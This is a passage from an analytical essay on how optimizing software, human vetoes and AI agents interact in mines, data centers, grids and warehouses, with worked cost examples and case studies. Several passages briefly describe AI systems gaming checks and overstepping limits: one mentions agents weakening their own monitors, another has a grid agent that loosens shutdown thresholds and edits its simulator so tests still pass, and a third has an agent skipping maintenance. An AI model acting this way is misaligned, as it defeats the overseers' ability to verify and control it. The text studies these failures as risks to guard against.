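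If the company then runs down the stockpiles and times its trains to the mill's output, a wrong veto leaves trucks queuing and trains half empty, and costs $40,000. Wrong vetoes then cost 0.98 × 0.05 × $40,000 = $1,960 per shift, so the right to veto produces a net loss of $560 per shift, even though the operator is as good as before. The right to veto breaks even when each wrong veto costs about $28,600.

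| Arrangement | Saved by correct vetoes | Lost to wrong vetoes | Net value per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles in place, wrong veto costs 5 | 1.4 | 0.245 | +1.16 |
| Tight schedule, wrong veto costs 40 | 1.4 | 1.96 | −0.56 |
| Tight schedule, supervisor must agree | 1.26 | 0.784 | +0.48 |
| Stockpiles restored, wrong veto costs 5 | 1.4 | 0.245 | +1.16 |

The third row shows the result if a supervisor confirms 90% of correct vetoes and 40% of wrong ones. This check makes the veto worthwhile again without extra stock, if there is time to ask and the supervisor has information of their own. A milder override, such as slowing the mill by a tenth while someone checks, could also make a mistake less damaging.

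Restoring the stockpiles works better here. Without them, the company does better to abolish the veto than to keep it, and abolishing it is worth zero. The stockpiles therefore add $1,155 per shift, or about $1.3 million a year at three shifts a day, on top of their value in a crusher breakdown. A study of stock levels that covered only breakdowns would omit this gain.

The table makes the veto look slightly better than it is on the tight schedule, because correct vetoes interrupt the neighbors just as mistaken ones do. If each correct veto also costs $40,000, the loss doubles to $1,120 per shift.

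In the first case, the right to veto saves almost six times what it costs, but managers could easily misjudge it because only 22% of the operator's vetoes are correct. A monthly review should therefore compare the money saved and lost rather than count mistakes. It should also keep injuries out of that calculation, because a low average value is no reason to remove someone's power to stop a machine that is about to hurt a person.

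### Field studies of overrides

Whether an operator's override helps depends heavily on what the operator knows that the software doesn't. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and merchants could override it to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in the growth stage. A plausible reason is that newer products have little sales history, so merchants are more likely to know something that isn't in the data.

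In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast that the inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation, in a sample of 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The two experiments covered different decisions, so they don't show how much of the difference came from moving the override from the output to the input. But the second design makes sense, because a merchant who expects a local repair chain to start servicing a new car model can enter that expectation as higher demand, and the algorithm still balances it against cost and stock.

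People don't reliably improve forecasts either. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and finds that human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped.

The same people make good and bad overrides, so a company might try to predict which overrides will be good. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace a product's discounts with a single one for all countries. These overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

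The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only overrides predicted to be poor, using a simple profit-margin prediction. This raised profit. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides in the treatment group. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, because the treatment blocked overrides with good predictions, which had raised profit, along with the bad ones. The managers' uniform discounts also show a boundary problem, since a manager may choose a price for one market and apply it to all the others.

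A filter like Zalando's suits pricing better than equipment. It allows or blocks overrides based on the algorithm's forecast, so it would tend to block a person who has noticed that the forecast is wrong. For a shirt, that reduces the margin somewhat, but in a mill it could mean blocking a critical veto.

Workers also override instructions that are hard to follow. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* studied packing at warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software specifies the box for each order and how to fill it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sometimes they had information the software lacked and found a better solution, and sometimes they took a larger box because the prescribed packing was too complicated. The researchers changed the algorithm to anticipate these switches to larger boxes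 and randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. For the packages the new version targeted, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The overrides were most useful here as evidence that the software's objective, which focused on filling the box, left out the difficulty of packing it.

### When the software itself was wrong

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave people faulty advice, which none of these experiments did deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analyzed 11,802 reports to a child welfare hotline there. Call workers decided whether to send someone to investigate each report. A tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, and a high enough score for one kind of risk flagged the case for mandatory investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the flag. The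 error made some of the tool's inputs wrong, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

The workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, compared with 57% of those flagged in error. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

The nine-point difference for flagged cases is fairly small, and a mill operator who was no better than that at telling good plans from bad ones might not be worth asking. But the workers were not supposed to follow every correct score, because risk was only one factor in the decision. The "correct" score was also only the model's output with the right inputs, so it could still be wrong about the child.

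De-Arteaga and colleagues think that two conditions helped. The workers had the call and the original records, so they didn't depend on the tool's summary, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study is a retrospective analysis of a real deployment, so it can't separate the two effects. Control rooms can easily copy the first condition by showing operators a direct reading from the equipment next to the optimizer's estimate. The second is lost as staff who learned the work before the tool existed retire, as Bainbridge pointed out about the first generation of operators.

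### Data-center cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centers. The operators learned from it but found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the later version, which controlled the cooling directly.

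Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect future energy use, and the system chose the actions with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. Eight safeguards surrounded this loop:

- The system discarded actions when its confidence in them was low.
- It checked the rest against limits that the operators had set, and the local control system then checked them again against its own limits.
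- The cloud system and the site stayed in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looked for violations of the safety constraints.
- After a violation, the cooling moved automatically to a neutral state.
- Transfers were gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- The site's older rules remained available as a backup.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands took priority.

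DeepMind also gave up some savings by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Even so, the improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

Because the objective was narrow, operators could leave AI control with little loss. An unnecessary exit wasted electricity but didn't stop any servers. If operators had gone back to the old rules for one day in thirty, the average saving would have dropped from 30% to 29%. The loss stays small only while the old rules can still cool the building. If better control lets the same chillers cool 20% more servers and the company installs them, it uses up the spare cooling capacity that the override depended on, and the old rules may no longer keep the building cool.

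DeepMind and Google later tried learned control in two other buildings with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The agent recommended setpoints to the existing controllers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it returned control to the building's standard sequence when it had no safe action left. But the agent used its own predictions to determine which actions were safe, so a bad enough prediction could have led it to treat a dangerous action as safe.

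Other companies have followed. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes lower energy and water use in a range of weather. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from learned control in a working data center. Benitez (2026) explains in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* that the software at Equinix, a data-center company, makes small airflow changes within fixed limits. Yet *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centers as still in its early stages. Benitez counts freeing technicians for other work as a benefit of the software, but it also gives them less practice at controlling the airflow.

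*LC-Opt* (2025) recommends several stages before a learned controller touches a live system. One is "shadow mode", in which the controller receives live data and calculates actions, but the site only records them and compares them with what the existing system did. It could also be useful to keep the old controller running in shadow mode after the new one takes over, so that engineers notice when the old one is no longer a usable backup.

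The boundary is now widening. NVIDIA (2026), which sells both the chips and software to manage them, says liquid-cooled AI data centers must coordinate computing, power and cooling. These chips indeed can't run for long without coolant, so a technician who closes a valve to stop a leak may interrupt a large computing job. If the software can first move the job elsewhere or save its progress, the technician can close the valve without much hesitation.

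### Safety systems outside the optimizer's reach

Some hazards develop too fast or are too serious to leave to anyone's judgment. In refineries and chemical plants, the international standard IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which detect a dangerous condition and bring the process to a safe state. A typical one closes a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. Under the standard, such a system should generally be separate from ordinary process control, so that one fault can't disable both.

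It also sets four levels of reliability for the safety system. At the second level, the system may fail to act between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed. Suppose an optimizer or ordinary controller pushes the pressure too high once every ten years, and the safety system fails once in 100 such events. An accident then happens about once every 1,000 years. But if both use the same pressure sensor, and its faults cause a tenth of these events, the safety system misses all of those. The accident rate becomes 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 per year, or about one every 92 years.

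A new optimizer can weaken this protection without changing the safety system. If the optimizer increases output by running closer to the pressure limit, dangerous events might rise from once every ten years to once a year. Accidents would then rise from one in 1,000 years to one in 100, even with separate sensors. Engineers should therefore review the safety system whenever the optimizer's objective or operating range changes, and treat every automatic shutdown as a warning.

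Automatic shutdowns cost money, so an optimizer whose objective penalizes downtime would gain from preventing them. It could do this safely by keeping the pressure lower, but raising the shutdown threshold would be dangerous. The optimizer must therefore not be able to change the threshold, particularly since some AI agents have already weakened the systems that monitored them.

A separate check on actions works better than a penalty in the objective. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a study of learned cooling control in which one controller learned from existing behavior and a further step corrected its unsafe actions before they took effect. That controller had far fewer temperature violations than one restrained only by a penalty in its reward, and it still saved substantial power.

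### Official guidance and the grid operator PJM

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend that every process that uses AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners define the performance and safety thresholds for doing so. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system, and owners should negotiate supplier contracts that let the operator switch off AI features.

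CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. It suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. It lists tighter coupling as a possible cause of cascading failures. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The guidance is voluntary and lets each owner choose the thresholds. A site could also follow the advice about keeping a person in the loop by having someone click "approve" all day. The veto calculation usefully adds a check on whether that person catches enough errors to justify the interruptions.

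PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has taken a similar position. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in October in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the company was not talking about autonomous operation of the grid, and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". Khan wants AI to help with forecasting, planning outages, coordinating gas with electricity and training operators. PJM already uses a tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications from new power plants.

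This is one executive's statement of current intentions, not a rule. It also leaves open how independent the operators' judgment will be. If one AI tool forecasts demand and another uses that forecast to recommend which plants to run, checking the recommendation against the forecast won't reveal errors in the forecast itself. The operator needs a second forecast or some raw data, as the hotline workers had.

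### Checking that an override works

The easiest check is to count how often people use the override. At Bagdad the metallurgists accepted more than 80% of TROI's recommendations, which by itself could mean that the advice was good or that they had stopped examining it. A longer record is more informative. The mill operator in the veto example should veto about 6.3% of plans, or between five and six in 90 shifts. Even if the optimizer became perfect, an operator who still rejected 5% of good plans would have only a 1% chance of going 90 shifts without a veto. A quarter with no vetoes therefore suggests that the operator's behavior has changed, regardless of any change in the optimizer. A sudden increase in vetoes is also worth investigating, since it may be the first sign of a faulty sensor or a change in the ore.

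How often operators veto plans doesn't show whether they veto the right ones, and an operator who works 180 shifts a year gets only three or four bad plans, too few to measure this. Drills can supply more. A trainer mixes ten bad plans with a larger number of good ones in a simulator and records both the bad plans caught and the good plans rejected. If the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 40%, correct vetoes save $800 per shift instead of $1,400. The veto is still worthwhile when a wrong veto costs $5,000, but the break-even cost drops from about $28,600 to $16,300.

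Operators also need to run the equipment themselves regularly. One manual shift a month maintains some of their skill and exposes faults, such as a valve that no longer responds to the local switch or a password that only the software team has. Any estimate of the optimizer's gains should subtract the production lost during these shifts.

Manual control is usable only if staff can take over in time. Suppose a server room reaches its temperature limit ten minutes after the cooling fails. If the staff take three minutes to notice, four to find the cause and two to switch over, they have a minute to spare. But if the slowest of several drills took 13 minutes, the room would have overheated that time. Drills should measure time from the fault, not the alarm, and should include a night shift. Where people can't be fast enough, as in the last minute before the Iberian blackout, the first response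 has to be automatic.

Individual drills can still miss a shared bottleneck. The pit, mill and railway may each manage a manual shift on different days, but if all three lose the optimizer together, the same two dispatchers may have to coordinate them all and could fall behind, as Southwest's crew schedulers did. A company should therefore take the whole optimizer offline for a shift while stockpiles are full, and record which subsystem has to stop first and after how long.

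## Finding the costs the objective leaves out

A mill operator can reject a bad plan, but the people who live next to the mine usually can't, and an optimizer won't protect them if its objective leaves out their costs. Widening the objective from the mine to the mill doesn't necessarily help them, and it can even raise the total cost when their costs are included.

### Blasting with a third cost

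In the earlier example, blasting effort x costs the mine x²/2 dollars per tonne and leaves the mill with a grinding cost of 8/x. Suppose blasting also shakes houses and spreads dust, which does x² dollars of damage per tonne to the neighbors. Neither the mine nor the mill counts this damage.

| What the decision-maker counts | Effort x | Mine's cost | Mill's cost | Damage to neighbors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
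| Mine only | 1 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 9.50 |
| Mine and mill | 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Everything | 1.39 | 0.96 | 5.77 | 1.92 | 8.65 |

Moving from x = 1 to x = 2 saves the mine and mill $2.50 per tonne, which they can report as a success. It costs the neighbors $3, so everyone together is 50 cents worse off. The total of all three costs is lowest when the cost of another unit of effort, x + 2x, equals the saving, 8/x². This happens when x³ = 8/3, or x ≈ 1.39.

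When the mine optimized alone, its objective left out both the mill and the damage to neighbors, and these omissions partly cancelled out. Leaving out the mill made the mine blast too little, which happened to protect the neighbors. Joint optimization removed that protection. Charging the mine for the damage without including the mill wouldn't help either, because the mine already blasts as little as it can and the total would stay at $9.50. The total falls to $8.65 only if the objective includes both the mill and the damage.

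Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) proved a general result of this type in *The General Theory of Second Best*. An ideal economy satisfies many conditions, for example that each price equals the cost of producing one more unit. If one of them can't be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them isn't necessarily better than meeting fewer. The textbook example is a polluting monopoly. It produces too little to keep its price high, which also limits its pollution, so breaking it up may do harm unless someone deals with the pollution too.

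Under the theory, a wider boundary can still be better, but someone has to estimate the outside costs before assuming that it is. If the damage is kx² per tonne, the total is 8.5 + k when the mine is optimized alone and 6 + 4k with joint optimization. Widening the boundary lowers the total as long as k is below about 0.83.

A wider objective also includes the costs that the subsystems it joins impose on one another. The grinding cost was an externality of this kind until the objective included it, and at $8 per tonne it was by far the largest. Joint optimization may also reduce some of the costs that are still left out. Finer rock takes less electricity to grind, so if the omitted cost were pollution from a power station, at 4/x dollars per tonne, joint optimization would halve it from $4 to $2. A reviewer can first identify which omitted costs the new plan would raise, then estimate only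 those.

### What happens to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when an optimizer keeps improving an incomplete objective. They describe the world by L attributes, such as output, clean air and workers' health, each measured so that more is better. The proxy objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The model has four main assumptions:

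- People's utility rises when any attribute rises and the others stay the same. The proxy rises in the same way with each attribute it includes.
- The attributes compete for shared resources. More of any attribute uses up more of them, and the total is limited.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimizer continues until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the world then settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Suppose some clean air were left above its minimum. The optimizer could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise output slightly. The proxy would rise, because it includes output but not air, so the optimizer would not have stopped in that state.

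Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds to their example starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7 and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

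| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises to its maximum and then falls below where it started. A company that judged the system by its first few months would see real improvement.

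A second theorem concerns the size of the loss. Under a condition called compactness, utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or very bad. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises two objections. The omitted attribute's floor may be high enough that people still end up better off than they began, as they would in the table if utility had started at 12. Compactness also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can plainly do harm in those cases.

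Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute omitted from the objective is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy objective for long enough does more harm than leaving things alone. Safe drinking water in a mining town would probably meet the condition, since no plausible gain in output would make up for losing it.

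The blasting example doesn't meet the shared-resource assumption, because harming the neighbors saves the mine and mill no more money beyond x = 2. The damage therefore stops at $4 per tonne instead of reaching the $16 it would be at x = 4. The theorem applies better to wastewater, if the mine can always save more by treating it less. For each omitted cost, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the savings from ignoring it ever stop growing.

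### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective can still be useful if the optimizer has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. This idea is related to proposals to penalize an AI agent's side effects. But keeping the omitted attributes fixed can also rule out most improvements. In the content example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resources at the start, so holding them fixed would leave nothing to gain.

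Revising the objective regularly is less restrictive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The objective should include whichever attributes are currently most sensitive. This guarantees improvement for a while, but only if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. If the optimizer might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

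Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. Each revision includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, holding the others fixed. In the example, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity with 0.07. Trading one for the other brings both to 5 and raises utility from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being raises utility to 20, the maximum.

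Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's more modest approach, "chill optimization", is to stop optimizing when things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This works only if people notice the decline in time and can identify its cause. Dust on a windowsill is easy to notice, but contaminated groundwater may take years to reach a well.

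### The right list with the wrong weights

Adding every missing attribute to the objective doesn't remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates. Every point on the Pareto frontier (the set of states in which raising one attribute means lowering another), however bad, maximizes some proxy of this type.

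In one example, an agent runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may still spend the whole budget on serving as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

One practical check based on the theorem is to calculate the total at the ends of the frontier. In the blasting example, if the objective counts all three costs but gives almost all the weight to grinding, the optimizer chooses x = 4 and the total is $26. If the weights on the mine and mill are reliable and only the weight on damage is in doubt, the frontier runs from x = 1 to x = 2 and the total can't exceed $10. Moderate errors raise the total much less. Counting only half of the damage leads to x = 1.59 and a total of $8.82, while counting double leads to x = 1.17 and a total of $8.89.

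Cross and colleagues also examine objectives that match people's values in nearly every situation. At a railway junction with two trains and two switches, people most want both trains to go straight. They accept a turn by either train, but if both turn, the trains collide. An agent that agrees with people about the other three outcomes but scores the collision highest would cause a crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million possible settings, so an agent could disagree with people about only one of them and still prefer the worst.

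These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but they don't estimate how common they are. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. In the restaurant type of model, the worst outcome can also occur only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape.

### Why the list stays incomplete

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective counts outages and simulation test results. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a major blackout grows. Anyone who foresaw this failure could forbid it, but there are too many possible failures to exclude one at a time.

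Their theorem makes this precise by showing that a safe objective for an extremely capable agent would need an impractical amount of information about what people want. The result depends on strong assumptions, notably that knowing how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value another. They relax this assumption for groups of similar outcomes, but people's values are probably more predictable than even the relaxed version allows. A mine's reviewers can learn a lot about the missing costs by asking the neighbors.

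Adding an easily measured stand-in for a missing cost can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) models an agent that must pass through an unpleasant step to reach a goal. Suppose the step loses 1 point, the goal earns 20, and returning to the step takes 50 periods on average. Repeating the cycle earns 19 points every 52 periods, or 0.37 per period. If the objective mistakenly awards 1 point for each period at the step instead of subtracting 1, the agent scores highest by staying there forever, which actually loses 1 point per period. Similarly, a mine that rewards its managers for holding consultation meetings may get many meetings but few changes to its plans.

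### Juukan Gorge

On May 24, 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto devastated two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia when it blasted the area to extend its Brockman 4 iron ore mine. The shelters were of great importance to the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples, and one contained evidence of human occupation going back 46,000 years. *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of an Australian parliamentary inquiry, found that Rio Tinto had considered four options for the mine and, to get the most ore, chose the only one that required destroying the shelters.

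Engineering News' *Rio Tinto's prize for blowing up ancient history* reports that about eight million tons of ore were at stake. The chief executive told the inquiry that the ore's net present value was around $135 million, or about $17 a ton, when the company made its plans in 2012 or 2013. For comparison, Rio Tinto's iron ore business made about $4.6 billion in the first half of 2020, or $135 million about every five days.

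Rio Tinto knew a lot about what it was going to destroy. Research it paid for had uncovered about 7,000 artifacts, including part of a 4,000-year-old belt made of human hair. An archaeological report it funded described one shelter as having "the highest archaeological significance in Australia". Some of this evidence emerged only after the state government approved the destruction in 2013, and the law provided no way to reopen the decision. The loss was therefore well known by the time of the blast, but it still had no weight in the plan.

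The PKKP had the strongest reason to object but very little power to do so. Their agreements with Rio Tinto barred them from criticizing its operations and from using heritage protection laws without its consent. State law gave them no right of appeal, and Rio Tinto never told them about the three options that would have spared the shelters. Federal law might have helped, but the PKKP received poor legal advice and there was confusion about which minister was responsible.

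Parliament of Australia's *A Way Forward* (2021), the inquiry's final report, gives conflicting accounts of whether the PKKP knew the shelters would be damaged. The PKKP's heritage manager said that a mine manager had promised in October 2019 that the shelters were in no danger. Rio Tinto denied this and said it had openly discussed the expected damage for years. The company had been in contact with the PKKP for 18 years, so counting meetings would have made the relationship look healthy.

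By mid-May 2020, workers had loaded many of the blast holes. According to the PKKP, Rio Tinto then removed explosives from some of them to protect other heritage sites that it had no permission to disturb, but left the explosives that threatened the shelters. If that is right, Rio Tinto changed its blasting plan at the last minute to stay within a legal limit, but not to protect shelters whose value was documented. Rio Tinto said it had considered other options and that the holes loaded on May 13 were the main cause of the damage.

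Including the railway and port in the mine plan's objective would not have protected the shelters. If better coordination had made the ore 10% more valuable, the destructive option would have been worth about $149 million, which would have increased the pressure to choose it.

Three senior executives lost their jobs. The inquiry called for a permanent halt to mining in the Juukan Gorge area, an end to the gag clauses and a review of existing permits to check that traditional owners had given informed consent. The Conversation's *Juukan Gorge inquiry puts Rio Tinto on notice* reports that the inquiry also found the problems were "not unique" to Rio Tinto. Western Australia introduced a new heritage law in July 2023 but repealed it within months and returned to an amended version of the old one. The amended law lets traditional owners seek a review of the minister's decisions and requires companies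 to report new information about a site.

### Pace and injuries in Amazon warehouses

At Amazon, the disputed harm is to people inside the operation. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee, then chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. The report found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also found that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers at other companies' warehouses. The figures differ partly because the industry average includes Amazon. For example, a company with half an industry's workers and twice its competitors' injury rate would be only 33% above the average.

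The committee's staff also described two internal Amazon studies. Project Soteria, which began in 2020, found a connection between pace and injuries. It recommended keeping two temporary pandemic policies, which had given workers more time off and paused discipline for those who missed speed targets. Project Elderwand, in 2021, linked back injuries among workers in robotic warehouses to the number of items they picked, and proposed ways to limit repetitive movements. Amazon did not adopt the recommendations. The staff attributed this partly to the company's worries about productivity and customers' experience.

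Amazon replied that the findings were wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. It said that a later internal review had found Soteria's analysis invalid, and that its recorded injury rate in the United States had fallen by 28% since 2019. That fall doesn't contradict the comparison with other companies, because Amazon's rate could still be higher than theirs. Whether a faster pace causes more injuries is harder to settle, since warehouses with a faster pace may also differ in layout, equipment and the type of goods. Amazon could test this by lowering the required pace in a random selection of similar warehouses and comparing injuries over the next year.

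The injuries were known, and employers bore part of their cost through insurance, medical care and lost time. Suppose a faster pace saves a warehouse $300,000 a year and causes ten more injuries, each costing the company $20,000 and the worker another $30,000. The company gains $100,000, while the company and workers together lose $200,000. Adding delivery times to the optimizer's objective would reward speed even more and still leave out the workers' $30,000 per injury.

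Amazon's safety researchers could recommend a slower pace but couldn't impose one, and a worker who slowed down alone risked discipline. Congress had repealed the federal standard on repetitive strain in 2001, so inspectors had to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. Later that December, Amazon settled several federal cases by agreeing to measures against repetitive strain injuries across its US warehouses.

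### Prices, limits, excluded areas and vetoes

Before choosing a remedy, a designer should calculate how much performance the system would lose by respecting the omitted interest. Sometimes it loses none, as when the Hunter Valley planners added contract shares to their model without reducing throughput. Otherwise, the best remedy depends on how well people can measure the harm, whether money can compensate for it, and how suddenly it grows.

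A price works well for harm that is measurable, grows gradually and can be repaired or compensated. If the mine and mill have to pay for the damage, their joint optimizer finds x = 1.39 without any other instruction. The price doesn't have to be exact. Charging half or double the true damage still gives a total below $8.90, compared with $10 when there is no charge. A tax would have the same effect on the blasting, but the neighbors are compensated only if the money goes to them.

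A hard limit is safer than a charge when harm jumps at a threshold. Suppose vibration starts to crack foundations above x = 1.5, adding $5 per tonne to the damage. A charge that covers only half of the original damage leads to x = 1.59, just past the threshold, and a total of $13.82. A limit of 1.5 keeps the total at $8.71. The solver's output at that limit would show that each extra unit of effort could save the mine and mill about $2.06. It would cost the neighbors $3 even without the cracks, so the limit is worth keeping. Dust or noise readings always just below the legal limit are a sign that the optimizer is saving money at someone else's expense and that the exact position of the limit matters a lot.

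Some places are irreplaceable, and their owners may not accept any amount of money for them. The designer should remove such an area from the model before the optimizer runs, so that no rise in the price of iron ore can bring it back into the plan. The excluded area also needs a buffer. Early outlines of the pit at Brockman 4 left out the Juukan shelters, but by Rio Tinto's own account the shelters were so close to the pit's edge that blasting was likely to affect them. The exclusion has to apply to every later version of the plan, because pits change shape as geologists learn more about the ore.

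All these remedies require someone to know about the harm in advance. An outside veto is useful when the designers don't know about the harm, or when the people affected understand it much better. To use the veto, they need to see the alternatives, including the ones the company rejected, and they need time before the first irreversible step. They must also be free to speak publicly and go to court without the company's permission. If new evidence appears after they have agreed, as it did at Juukan Gorge, they should be able to decide again.

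An outside veto, like an operator's veto, does harm when someone misuses it. A single landowner could hold up a valuable railway to demand a large payment. A temporary veto limits this problem when the harm it is meant to prevent is reversible. A warehouse safety committee, for example, could suspend a faster pace for three months while it collects injury data. A delay helps a rock shelter only if it comes before the blast, so the people who can order the delay must know the blast date.

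## Setting an AI agent's objective and its authority

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email, databases and control software. A routing program can only produce routes, but an AI agent can do whatever its accounts permit, including things nobody considered when setting up the accounts. An agent that works across departments may therefore be able to do much more than it is authorized to do.

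### Four settings

A designer has to choose how many effects the agent's objective counts, how far into the future the objective extends, which decisions the agent may make without asking, and what it can read. A designer can easily change several of these by accident. For example, an ordinary login to the mill's control system may let the agent change the mill's settings as well as read them, while a read-only account would only let it read them.

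*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to distinguish what an agent has an incentive to observe from what it has an incentive to control. A program that screens job applications may have an incentive to observe the candidates' ethnicity, and restricting its information helps with this problem. Restricting authority helps when an agent that learns from rewards has an incentive to control the mechanism that issues them.

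The objective's time horizon can be too short or too long. An agent whose objective covers only the current shift gains by running down the stockpile. Covering a whole month removes that incentive, but it also rewards plans with many steps, which people find harder to check.

A small example shows how objective and authority interact. A train is due to leave at noon, but the mill is behind and the train is only half full. The agent has three options:

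- Leaving on time costs the railway $2,000 in wasted space and delays a ship, which costs $40,000.
- Waiting two hours to fill the train costs the railway $5,000 and doesn't delay the ship.
- Skipping the mill's morning maintenance would fill the train by noon at no cost to the railway or the ship, but a worn part would then fail and cost the mill $60,000.

| Costs the agent counts | What it may decide | Its choice | Total cost |
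|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Trains | Leave half full | $42,000 |
| Railway and ship | Trains | Wait | $5,000 |
| Railway | Trains and mill | Skip maintenance | $60,000 |
| Railway and ship | Trains and mill | Skip maintenance | $60,000 |
| Railway, ship and mill | Trains and mill | Wait | $5,000 |

An agent with a narrow objective and narrow authority is easy to test and override, but it ignores the ship. Widening only the objective makes the agent take the ship into account, as it did for the cooperative controllers in the chemical plants. But the agent still can't use the mill, even when that would be safe, and it now has a reason to persuade the mill's staff to help.

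Wide authority with a narrow objective is the worst combination. The agent acts as if the mill's maintenance costs nothing, much as the theorem about omitted attributes predicts. Adding the ship to its objective doesn't help, because the agent's decisions can still affect maintenance costs that the objective leaves out.

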